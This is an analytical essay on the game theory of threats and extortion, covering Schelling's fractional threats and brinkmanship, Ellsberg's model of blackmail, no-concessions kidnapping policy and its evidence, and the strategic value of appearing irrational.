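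This analysis has to include commitment as a separate move. Suppose the threatener can first sign a contract that imposes a penalty of 2 on him if he lets a refusal pass. If he signs, letting a refusal pass gives him 1 − 2 = −1, so he would rather do the harm and get 0. The target then expects 0 from refusing and 1 from complying, so he complies. The threatener therefore expects 2 if he signs and 1 if he doesn't. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game, the threatener signs and the target complies, so neither the penalty nor the harm occurs. Whether the threat is credible depends on whether such a contract exists, which the theory does not determine and which has to be established case by case.

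Myerson argues that Schelling's book helped cause this change in game theory. Most theorists in the 1950s studied what groups of players could guarantee themselves by cooperating. When they studied players' separate strategies, they usually followed von Neumann in reducing a game to a table in which everyone chooses at once. Such a table tends to hide the timing and information on which Schelling's examples depend. In 1964 Selten ended a paper on cooperative games by noting that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and that the cooperative approach had assumed these questions away. He and John Harsanyi later credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

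Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses the same method on a deliberately simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States can attack the Soviet missile sites or blockade the island:

- If it attacks, the Soviet Union can fight, which gives each side −10, or do nothing, which gives the United States 5 and the Soviet Union −15.
- If it blockades, the Soviet Union can respect the blockade, which gives the United States 2 and the Soviet Union −2. If the Soviet Union tries to run it, the United States can fight, which gives each side −10, or give way, which gives the United States −15 and the Soviet Union 5.

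The Soviet Union would fight after an attack, because −10 is better than −15. The United States would also fight if the Soviet Union ran the blockade, for the same reason. The Soviet Union therefore respects the blockade, and the United States prefers blockading to attacking. The blockade works because it leaves the last step towards war to the Soviet Union.

Slantchev then makes war twice as bad for the United States as for the Soviet Union, with payoffs of −10 and −5. The Soviet Union still respects the blockade, because it prefers −2 to −5. By Schelling's definitions, however, the United States is only giving a warning, because it would rather fight than give way. The example shows that comparing the two sides' losses is irrelevant to a warning, but it doesn't cover the harder case, in which the threatener would rather give way.

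### The fractional threat

Luce and Raiffa's criterion has more merit if a threat can fail by mistake. A threatener who is certain to succeed doesn't have to care how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, but he does if there is some chance he will have to do it. Schelling showed that he may then do better with a fractional threat, in which he threatens to carry out the harm only with some stated probability.

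In Schelling's example, the threatener gets 1 and the target gets 0 if the target complies. If the target refuses and the threatener does nothing, these payoffs are reversed. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target gets −*X* and the threatener gets −*Y*. Let *P* be the probability that the threat fails whatever its size, perhaps because the message does not arrive, the target has already committed himself, or the threatener has misjudged what the target wants. The threatener commits himself to carrying out the threat with probability π if the target refuses.

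A target who has understood the threat can expect (1 − π) × 1 − π*X* from refusing and 0 from complying. He therefore complies if

π > 1/(1 + *X*).

If π is above this minimum, the threat succeeds with probability 1 − *P* and gives the threatener 1. It fails with probability *P*, and he can then expect −π*Y*. So the threat is worth

(1 − *P*) − *P*π*Y*

to him. This is more than the 0 he would get without a threat only if

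π < (1 − *P*)/(*PY*).

The value falls as π rises, so he should choose a probability just above the minimum.

Suppose *X* = 4, *Y* = 10 and *P* = 0.2. The minimum is then 1/5, or 0.2, and the maximum is 0.8/2, or 0.4.

| Probability of harm (π) | Target's expected payoff from refusing | Value of the threat to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
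| 1.00 | −4.00 | −1.20 |

If the threatener would carry out the threat with probability 0.10, the target always refuses, so the threatener only exposes himself to harm. A certain threat makes the target comply whenever he can, but the threatener loses 10 in the one case in five when it fails, for an average loss of 1.2. If he would carry out the threat with a probability just above 0.2, he can expect to gain almost 0.4. For these values of *X* and *Y*, a certain threat is worth making only if *P* is below 1/11, while a fractional threat can be worth making as long as *P* is below 1/3.

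The threatener randomises to scale down a harm that he can't divide. Unlike a poker player, who randomises to keep his opponent from guessing his move, he wants the target to know the odds. If he could divide the harm, as with a fine, he could threaten a fifth of it with certainty instead of a one-in-five chance of all of it, and get the same result.

Schelling acknowledged that treating *P* as independent of π was a special assumption. It would hold if, for instance, some burglars stole for money and would respond to a known risk of punishment, while the rest stole for fun and would ignore any punishment. If burglars differed by degrees in how easily they were deterred, a larger threat would deter more of them, and the best probability could be well above the minimum.

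The advantage of a fractional threat also depends on the payoffs. Slantchev models a defender who doesn't know whether his challenger is weak or tough. Only a weak challenger will back down, and only if the risk of war is above 80 per cent. On Schelling's scale, *X* and *Y* are both 1/4 in this model, so war is only slightly worse for either side than giving way. A threat of certain war is worth making if the challenger is less than 80 per cent likely to be tough, and a fractional threat is worth making if that likelihood is below about 83 per cent. Fractional threats help much more when the harm is large compared with what is at stake, as in a nuclear crisis.

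They also make commitment easier. In the example with *Y* = 10, the threatener would still rather do nothing after a refusal. He would need a penalty above 10 to make himself carry out a threat of certain harm, but only a little over 2 to make himself take a 20 per cent risk of the same harm.

A threatener may also cause the harm by accident before the target can comply. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun on him. The driver speeds up and says he will crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker won't believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, so both are in danger for at least a few moments. If the risk of an early accident is απ, where α is a fixed fraction, and nothing else can go wrong, the threat is worth making only if π is below 1/(α(1 + *Y*)). If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash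 at sixty, the driver would have no threat to make.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threatener normally weakens his position by saying that he *may* do the harm, because he admits that he still has a choice and the target can guess that he will choose not to. Schelling found an exception, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", in cases where the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over unless his companion rows, the companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, he may tip it over whether he means to or not, so the companion has a reason to row.

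The pure form of such a threat uses an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. On one result, the box starts a total war. The owner sets it running, shows his adversary that he can't stop it himself, and says that it will run until the adversary meets his demands. He never has to decide to start a war, so his unwillingness to start one doesn't weaken the threat.

Slantchev explains the effect of chance with a modified game of chess. Both players suffer a disaster, worse than losing, if one has a knight across the middle of the board and the other has a queen across it. If the disaster is automatic, it never happens, because neither player will complete the combination. The first player to move his queen across therefore keeps the other's knights back. Now suppose a referee rolls a die each turn while both pieces are across, and the disaster happens only on a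 six. The second player can then move his knight across and wait for his opponent to withdraw. Because completing the combination now risks disaster rather than guaranteeing it, either player can threaten to do so. But the disaster is now possible, and it is more likely than not if neither player withdraws within four turns.

Schelling applied this to a problem in American strategy in the 1950s. The United States had threatened massive nuclear retaliation even against fairly small acts of aggression, and many people doubted that it would carry out the threat. Schelling suggested that a limited war could deter an opponent even if the West was unlikely to win it. The war would cause losses directly and also raise the risk of a general war through a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. He compared the Western troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a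 greater chance of an explosion. He pictured brinkmanship as taking place on a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where someone roped to his adversary can slip despite his best efforts.

A risk of this kind can still work after the opponent has ignored it once. If a threatener says that he may retaliate and then doesn't, he confirms that he was unwilling. But if the opponent creates a crisis and no war follows, the opponent has learned little about the danger of the next one, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

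Chance is especially useful for making an opponent act, which Schelling called compelling, rather than deterring him from acting. A deterrent threat can wait until the opponent acts, but to compel him, the threatener often has to start the punishment and continue until the opponent complies. The threatener cannot sensibly start a certain disaster, but may be able to start a small risk of one. A risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year, so the method makes sense only if the opponent can comply quickly.

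Theorists often conclude that the side willing to run the greater risk will win. Slantchev points out that this need not happen if neither side knows how determined the other is. The less determined side may bluff, and its opponent may give way for fear that it isn't bluffing.

### Chance and human choice

The roulette box takes the decision to go to war away from its owner. But in a real crisis, a leader usually still has to give the order after an accident or a false alarm. The political scientist Robert Powell objected in 1985 that Schelling's threat therefore depends on someone acting irrationally. If such behavior is implausible, he argued, there is "nothing to be left to chance".

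Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), accept that leaders keep this choice but deny that it removes the risk. A rational leader would not choose mutual destruction, but an angry, frightened or humiliated one might, and neither side can be sure how the other's leader will react. They describe three sources of risk:

- **Accidents.** A leader may overreact to a chance event.
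- **Self-control.** Leaders differ in how well they control their responses to provocation, and may not know their own biases.
- **Control of others.** Someone else may act without permission, and the leader who has to respond may misread the adversary's intentions.

During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without permission from Moscow. Neither event started a war, because someone still had to choose to escalate. According to Pauly and McDermott, such events put pressure on both governments because neither could predict whether anyone would make that choice.

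In his chapter, Schelling names panic, madness and mischief among the possible causes of an inadvertent war, and mentions the limited "intellectual and emotional ability" of officials in a crisis. Pauly and McDermott's claim that his theory "discounts humans" is therefore too strong as a description of the chapter. But Schelling didn't explain how these failings turn an accident into a war, and his clearest example is a machine. Pauly and McDermott fill this gap with a theory about individual leaders. They don't estimate how likely a leader is to lose control, which matters a great deal to anyone who makes a threat.

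The calculation of the fractional threat assumes that both parties know π and that the threatener can set it just above the minimum, but nobody can set or measure the chance that a president will lose his temper. Suppose, with *X* = 4, that the real risk is 21 per cent but the target believes it is 15 per cent. The target then expects to gain by refusing, and both parties face a risk that would have made him comply if he had known its size.

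## Extortion and the defences of its target

Schelling mostly studied threats from the threatener's side. In the opening chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he remarked that nobody had published a theory of the target's side. He allowed that works on "the pure theory of blackmail" might be circulating in the underworld, but said the public had no guide to using or resisting extortion, although parents would have liked one. He added in a footnote that Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had just lectured on the subject.

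Extortion means making a threat only to get what one demands. A racketeer who threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays him has no other reason to burn it.

### Joining two games

Schelling showed that two games can each offer no useful threat when played separately, yet permit extortion when the same people play both at once. He drew the games as graphs without numbers, so the amounts below are an illustration that fits his description.

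In the first game, two players called North and East can each give the other $10 or keep it. Both keep it. Neither can threaten the other, because the only alternative to keeping the money is giving it away, which the other would welcome. In the second game, each player can take a step that earns both players $15 apiece. Both take it, so each gets $30. Neither needs to threaten the other, because they want the same thing.

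If they play the games together, East can commit himself to withholding his step in the second game unless North gives him $10 in the first. North gets $30 − $10 = $20 if he complies and $15 if he refuses, so he complies. East ends up with $40 instead of $30. Carrying out the threat would have cost East $15, but he never has to do it. North could have extorted $10 from East if he had committed himself first. The threat works only because East's step is worth more than $10 to North.

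As far as the first game is concerned, East might as well threaten to burn down North's house. Schelling thought such gratuitous threats are often hard to make because they require an occasion and a means of communication, are often illegal or immoral, and may provoke resistance out of stubbornness. Putting two negotiations on the same agenda gives the extortionist an occasion to make the threat.

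North can therefore protect himself by keeping the games separate. He can refuse to discuss them together, or give each game to a different agent whose pay depends only on that game. The agent in charge of the $10 loses nothing if East withholds his step in the second game, so he has no reason to pay. North can also insist on playing the second game first, because once East has taken his step, he has nothing left to withhold.

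If North can bind himself to keep the $10 before East makes the threat, he is safe as well. But the ability to bind himself can hurt him if the second game comes first, because East can then refuse to take his step until North has bound himself to hand over the $10. If North could not bind himself, this demand would be pointless, because he could promise the money and then keep it.

### Ellsberg's model of blackmail

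*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) is the published version of the lecture Schelling had mentioned, which Ellsberg gave on 10 March 1959. Ellsberg treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, coercion, defined as influencing another person's choice by threats. In his model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish the victim.

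Suppose the victim gets 100 if he resists and goes unpunished, 80 if he complies, and 0 if he resists and the threatener punishes him. If he thinks the probability of punishment is *p*, he can expect 100(1 − *p*) from resisting. This is less than 80 if *p* is above 0.2, so he complies if he thinks the risk of punishment is greater than one in five. In general, the critical risk is

(refuse unpunished − comply)/(refuse unpunished − refuse punished).

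If the target's payoffs are 1 for refusing unpunished, 0 for complying and −*X* for refusing and being punished, this gives 1/(1 + *X*), Schelling's minimum probability of punishment for a fractional threat to work. Schelling's threatener chooses that probability and tells the target, whereas Ellsberg's victim has to guess whether the threatener will punish him at all.

The threat can work even if the victim thinks it is probably a bluff. With these payoffs, a victim who is 70 per cent sure that the threatener won't punish him still complies. The threatener can lower the critical risk by asking for less or by threatening something worse. If he halves his demand, so that complying leaves the victim with 90, the critical risk falls to 0.1. It also falls to 0.1 if he keeps the original demand but threatens to leave the victim with −100.

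Ellsberg listed four ways to make a costly threat more plausible:

- The threatener binds himself irrevocably.
- He puts up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down.
- He makes the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do.
- He appears irrational, or actually is irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

The first two are forms of commitment. The third works because the victim doesn't need to be convinced that punishing him would benefit the blackmailer. In the example, he complies if he sees slightly more than a one-in-five chance that it would. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, because it depends on how people estimate payoffs and risks, which logic alone can't determine.

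The formula also shows that a target can protect himself by making compliance worse for himself. If complying left him with 50 instead of 80, the critical risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. If it left him with less than 0, the critical risk would be above 1, and even certain punishment wouldn't make him comply. Schelling made the same point with one of his graphs. When he lowered the target's payoff from giving in until it was worse than the threatened punishment, the target did better, because the threatener no longer had any reason to make the threat.

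### How a target can make himself a poor victim

An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling pointed out that the law makes sense as a defence, though it may seem cruel to punish the victims. In the example above, a penalty of 30 for complying would raise the critical risk to 0.5, and a penalty of more than 80 would make the victim immune to the threat, if he expected the authorities to catch him.

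The secret ballot protects voters from threats without relying on catching anyone. Because a voter can't prove how he voted, anyone who threatened him would have to punish or spare him without knowing whether he had obeyed. The ballot also prevents him from selling his vote, which Schelling called a nuisance to voters who would like to sell.

Many institutions protect people by removing their power to make a decision. Time locks on bank vaults stop the staff from opening them under threat, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks. Many universities don't allow instructors to change a grade once it is on record. A police officer can protect himself from a driver's threats if, before speaking to the driver, he writes the car's licence number on a numbered ticket that he can't erase.

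A target can also defend himself by being hard to reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Schelling suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, that the law could require the immediate confinement of all the victim's interested friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper couldn't contact them. Employers can protect watchmen from both threats and bribes by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs. In principle, Schelling wrote, someone could even evade extortion by drugging his brain or breaking the hand he signs cheques with.

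If the threat is meant to stop the target from doing something, his best defence is to do it before anyone makes the threat. If he can't finish in time, he can start in a way that commits him to finishing. For example, a government may begin an invasion with a force too small to win. Withdrawing that force would damage the government's prestige too much, so it is committed to bringing in a larger one later. If the threatener has only one large punishment available, the target may be able to proceed in steps too small to provoke it.

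### Obstinacy has to come first

Targets who can't use any of these devices may still try to convince the threatener that they won't understand the threat, won't believe it or are too obstinate to give in. Schelling thought genuine ignorance or obstinacy might work best, because it is more convincing than a pretence. But he stressed that targets have to show it before the threatener commits himself, because once the committed threat is on its way, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

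To see why, suppose that in the example above the threatener gets 20 if the victim complies, 0 if he makes no threat and −10 if he has to punish the victim. If he knows in advance that the victim will refuse, a committed threat would leave him with −10 instead of 0, so he doesn't make one, and the victim keeps his 100. If the threatener has already committed himself, the victim gets 80 by complying and 0 by refusing, and a refusal leaves the threatener with −10.

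The threatener usually won't be certain whether the victim will refuse. If he puts the probability of refusal at *q*, his expected payoff from a committed threat is 20(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 20 − 30*q*, which is positive if *q* is below two thirds. He will therefore still threaten a victim who seems only half likely to refuse. Under these assumptions, a weak reputation for obstinacy gives the victim no benefit, and if he acts on it by refusing, he suffers the punishment and ends up worse off than if he had given in.

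Real commitments often develop gradually, and each side may learn of the other's only from newspapers or hearsay. Both may therefore bind themselves before either knows the other has done so, as when the buyer and seller bargain by letter.

### A pledge never to negotiate

Some governments use this defence when they announce that they will never make concessions to kidnappers, which is supposed to deter kidnappings. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to a refusal that came too late to deter the kidnapping it concerned. In March 1973, the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about this demand by a reporter, President Nixon said of giving in to blackmail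 that "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The kidnappers heard the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Nixon's refusal became the general policy for later kidnappings.

The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* when a government would want to commit itself to such a policy. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely a hostage-taking mission is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, based on their chances of taking hostages and of winning concessions. The game can end without an attack, with a failed attack, or with a successful attack after which the government either gives in or refuses.

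An example with made-up numbers shows how these parts interact. Suppose half of all missions fail, and the terrorists lose 4 when one fails. If they take hostages, they gain 10 if the government gives in and 2 from publicity if it refuses. If they are sure it will refuse, they expect ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1, so they don't attack. But if they think the chance of a concession is more than one in four, they expect to gain, so they attack. A pledge they only half believe is not enough to deter them. If publicity were worth 5 instead of 2, they would attack even if they were certain of a refusal. Security can replace the pledge, because if more than about 71 per cent of missions failed, the terrorists would not attack even if the government always gave in.

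The government doesn't know in advance who the hostages will be. If the terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing may harm the government more than giving in, and it will regret its pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that looked best beforehand no longer looks best when it has to be carried out. The pledge thus has the same weakness as a threat. Terrorists who understand this may attack in the hope of taking a hostage important enough that the government will give in.

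Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments willing to make concessions to hostage takers. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to release prisoners in exchange for schoolchildren terrorists had seized at Maalot in May 1974. Sandler and Arce conclude that a pledge not to give in works only if the terrorists believe it, the government knows what it would lose by refusing, the terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and security is good enough to prevent attacks from succeeding. They doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. A constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in could make the pledge more binding, as could the damage to the government's reputation if it expects to face more kidnappers.

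A reputation for toughness may also lose its value after the first attack. Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013) model terrorism as a negotiation that turns into a war of attrition if it fails. In their model, the terrorist is less likely to start a conflict with a government that appears tough. But once he has attacked, the government's expected payoff from the rest of the conflict doesn't depend on how tough it seemed. This result agrees with Schelling's point about timing.

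### Evidence from kidnappings

Researchers can't observe the kidnappings that a policy prevented, so they have to estimate how many there would have been without it. In a University of Maryland database, Jenkins counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German citizens. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies against concessions, yet the counts are highest for their citizens. There may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places, so this doesn't show that the policies fail.

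Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used a statistical model to estimate how often kidnappings happen and look for dates when the rate changed. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. The table gives their figures, as Jenkins reports them, for the share of cases that ended in a concession.

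| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, cases involving Americans ended in concessions more often than cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Jenkins suggests that this reflects the secret arms deals of the 1980s and concessions by other governments to free American hostages. A kidnapper in those years who judged by this record rather than the official policy would have had little reason to avoid Americans.

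Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013. They also estimate that the median rate of kidnappings rose by 80 per cent for the European Union group after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the ten paying countries after 2008. The two results are not independent, because eight of the ten countries also belong to the European Union. They credit the American and British policy with preventing a similar increase, but expect terrorists to keep kidnapping Americans and Britons out of grievance and for publicity.

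Two other studies, both summarised by Jenkins, found no sign that kidnappers choose victims from countries that pay. In a 2015 report, Loertscher and Milton, at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, studied kidnappings by jihadist groups and found no clear increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms. In their view, kidnappers usually take whoever happens to be within reach. In 2017, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman of the think tank New America examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

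These findings don't rule out that ransoms encourage kidnapping in general. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find and learn his nationality later, a French ransom makes it more profitable to kidnap any foreigner, including an American. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. A government that refuses to pay would then protect its own citizens only slightly, because citizens of other countries would share the benefit. But indiscriminate kidnapping wouldn't explain why Brandt and colleagues found different trends for different groups of countries. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans, so geography may account for part of the difference.

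The harm that refusing concessions does to hostages is easier to see. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages, compared with 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. For British hostages alone, the figure was 32 per cent. The New America study found that these groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Jenkins thinks the refusal to make concessions is only part of the reason, because the jihadists were also especially hostile to the United States.

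*Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article in favour of paying, argues that most terrorist groups don't take hostages mainly for money. It gives the example of 17 hostages held by the Islamic State in Syria, for whom the group demanded no ransom until many months after their capture. This weakens the case for refusing ransoms in particular. But the article also says that kidnappers usually start with political demands, such as the release of prisoners, which a policy against all concessions would also refuse. A pledge to refuse does not deter kidnappers who mainly want publicity or an excuse to kill their hostages.

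Refusal can also lead kidnappers to choose other targets. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began to kidnap corporate executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in and faced growing demands. It released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to give in.

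Some governments have tried to stop families from paying ransoms. Italy's 1991 freeze on the assets of kidnapped people's families was close to one of Schelling's suggestions, that a target could have his own assets legally impounded. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time "with little apparent effect", but gives no figures. He expects such bans to drive negotiations underground, and thinks many people would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative. Kidnappers know that a family can still comply if it can borrow money and pay in secret.

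Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. Their governments had responded differently to demands, but all had suppressed the guerrilla groups, often brutally. Brandt and colleagues, however, found that killing or wounding terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings. They attribute this to the predominance of religious fundamentalists among the groups they studied.

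## Strategic irrationality: when being unreasonable pays

A target who really is obstinate doesn't have to pretend to be, and a government that would never regret refusing a kidnapper doesn't have to make its pledge convincing. Schelling concluded from cases like these that it is not always an advantage in a conflict to be "inalienably and manifestly rational". If a person can't switch off his rationality or hide it, his opponent knows that he will always take the best option left to him, and can try to make surrender that option.

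Schelling's example is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling had also heard that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, values that make them hard to discipline and good at coercing others. An inmate who doesn't care about injury can threaten to cut a vein in his arm, and the staff have little to threaten him with in return. A reputation for losing control, or a practised inability to hear, can serve the same purpose. Schelling admitted that the hospital story was second-hand, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

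Schelling saw rationality as a collection of attributes rather than a single scale, and people and organisations can lack different ones. Their values may be inconsistent, their calculations faulty or their messages garbled, or they may be groups whose members want different things. Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may all have been irrational, he wrote, but not in the same way. Some of the attributes are as ordinary as a working hearing aid or a reliable postal service, so a person can deliberately get rid of them. This is why Schelling could count "drugging his brain" among a target's defences. He concluded that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". Parfit later developed this idea with an example that also involves a drug.

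### Four kinds of unreasonable bargainer

The man on the porch could be any of four types of person. He may be a sane man who has rubbed his eyes red. He will walk away if the householder refuses, so he gains only as long as people believe his act.

He may have lost control of himself. If so, he might really stab himself, but he might also do it after getting the $10, or stab the householder.

A bargainer who seems unreasonable may be able to calculate perfectly well but hate being refused so much that he would rather get hurt than leave with nothing. Game theorists wouldn't call him irrational, because they take a player's preferences, including vengefulness, as given and ask only whether he acts on them consistently.

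A calm person can also use someone else's unreasonableness by choosing an agent for his temper and having no way to call him back. A motorist does something similar when he leaves a claim to his insurance company. Schelling also mentioned proposals for "nuclear sharing", which would have put the means of retaliation in the hands of whoever was most determined to use them. The risk is that an agent who won't back down for the opponent may not back down for his employer either.

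Ellsberg separated two of these cases in *The Political Uses of Madness*, a lecture he gave in Boston on 26 March 1959. McManus describes it in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019). Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war does better if he is "convincingly mad", which he can be in two ways. He can be unpredictable, so that his victim thinks "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be quite predictable but have abnormal payoffs, for example because he doesn't mind the costs of war or cares only about total victory.

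Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk shows when unpredictability is enough to make a threat work. The victim in the earlier example, who got 100 for refusing unpunished and 80 for complying, gave in only if the risk of punishment was above 20 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance would not make him comply. But if the punishment is a nuclear war, and he values it at −1,900 rather than the 0 in that example, the critical risk is 20/2,000, or 1 per cent.

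Ellsberg's main example was Hitler, who he thought relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and on abnormal payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland in 1938. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice.

### What the argument needs

The argument that it pays to be unreasonable has four premises:

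1. Other people choose what to do according to what they expect the bargainer to do.
2. They can see that he has the unreasonable trait.
3. The trait makes it best for them to act in a way that suits him better.
4. It costs him less in the rest of his life than it gains him here.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each can fail.

Expectations influence only people who still have a choice and think about it. Schelling noted that threats often can't control madmen or small children. A mad bargainer therefore does best against a sane one, since two mad bargainers may both refuse to yield and end up in conflict. Herman Kahn, another strategist at RAND who wrote of the "rationality of irrationality", made this point with the game of Chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). His skilful player gets into the car visibly drunk, throws whisky bottles out of the window, wears very dark glasses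 and, once the car is going fast, throws out the steering wheel. Kahn added that this player has a problem if his opponent tries the same strategy.

The driver uses the bottles and glasses to make the trait visible. But anyone can buy dark glasses, and they prove nothing if sober drivers wear them too. Throwing away the steering wheel is better evidence because it changes what the driver can do, which makes it an ordinary commitment.

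Even a visible and genuine trait can lead the target to refuse if he doubts that complying will spare him. Under Ellsberg's original payoffs, if a mad blackmailer will attack with probability 0.3 when the victim refuses, refusing is worth 70, so the victim prefers to comply and get 80. But if the blackmailer may also attack after the victim complies, with probability *r*, complying is worth 80(1 − *r*), which is less than 70 if *r* is above 12.5 per cent. The victim then refuses, although the probability of attack after a refusal is still 0.3.

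A model of a single encounter leaves out the harm that being unreasonable can do a person elsewhere, so that harm is easy to overlook. The man with bloodshot eyes may get his $10 and then find that nobody will lend him money or give him a job. He is also left with a wound if the householder shuts the door.

### Emotions as guarantees

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer used this reasoning to explain why people have strong emotions. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), he argued that anger can make a threat credible and gratitude can make a promise credible, because both lead people to act against their material interests. Both emotions must be responses to what somebody else has done. Constant malice would not guarantee a threat, because a malicious person would do the harm whether or not the other party complied.

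Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase. If someone steals it and he presses charges, he gets it back but loses $300 in earnings for the day in court. A thief who knows the man cares only about money can safely steal it. The thief will leave it alone if he knows the man would be too outraged to let the matter drop, and the man then keeps his briefcase without losing any earnings.

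A man without a temper loses $200 whenever a thief is tempted, while a man with one loses $300, but only when the thief isn't deterred. If his temper deters a fraction *d* of tempted thieves, he loses an average of $300(1 − *d*) per tempted thief, which is less than $200 if *d* is above one third. A bad temper that people usually notice can therefore leave him better off even in purely material terms, but one that nobody can see is worse than having no temper.

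Frank knew that calculating people would gain by faking such emotions, but he argued that imitations are imperfect because blushes, tones of voice and some facial muscles are hard to control. He reported experiments in which people who had talked to each other for about half an hour predicted better than chance who would cheat in a game played once. These results are evidence that people can detect trustworthiness face to face. They are weaker evidence that people can detect vengefulness, or that governments can detect either trait in a leader they know mainly from reports and speeches.

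Other work gives the idea some support. McManus cites several experiments in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or by changing their emotions unpredictably. She also describes a model by Little and Zeitzoff (2017) in which preferences evolve over generations. In this model, evolution may favour "irrationally tough" types, who get better offers because they reject low ones even when fighting would be worse for them.

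### A reputation for stubbornness

Pretending to be mad can work even when everyone knows that the supposed madman is probably sane. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982, as did Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in a separate paper that year. Both papers addressed a puzzle that Selten had published in 1978.

A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible rival in each, one town at a time. It earns 2 in a town if the rival stays out, 0 if it shares the market with him and −1 if it fights a price war. The rival gets 0 by staying out, gains ½ if the store shares and loses ½ if it fights. The store's only reason to fight is to deter later rivals. In the last town there are none left to deter, so it will share. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out, so he knows the store has nothing to gain by fighting him either. The same reasoning applies back to the first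 town, so every rival enters and the store earns nothing.

Now suppose the rivals think there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner is a stubborn type who always fights. A rival stays out if he thinks the chance of a fight is at least 50 per cent. In the last town, only a stubborn owner would fight, so the last rival stays out if he thinks the owner is at least 50 per cent likely to be stubborn.

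In the town before, a rational owner may fight to look stubborn. If he always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight. In equilibrium he fights just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's belief that he is stubborn to ½. If that belief was *p* before the fight, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, requires *p* divided by the total chance of a fight to equal ½. The total chance is therefore 2*p*, and the rival in this town stays out if 2*p* is at least ½, that is, if *p* is at least ¼. One town earlier, the same calculation gives a threshold of ⅛, and the threshold halves again with each town further back.

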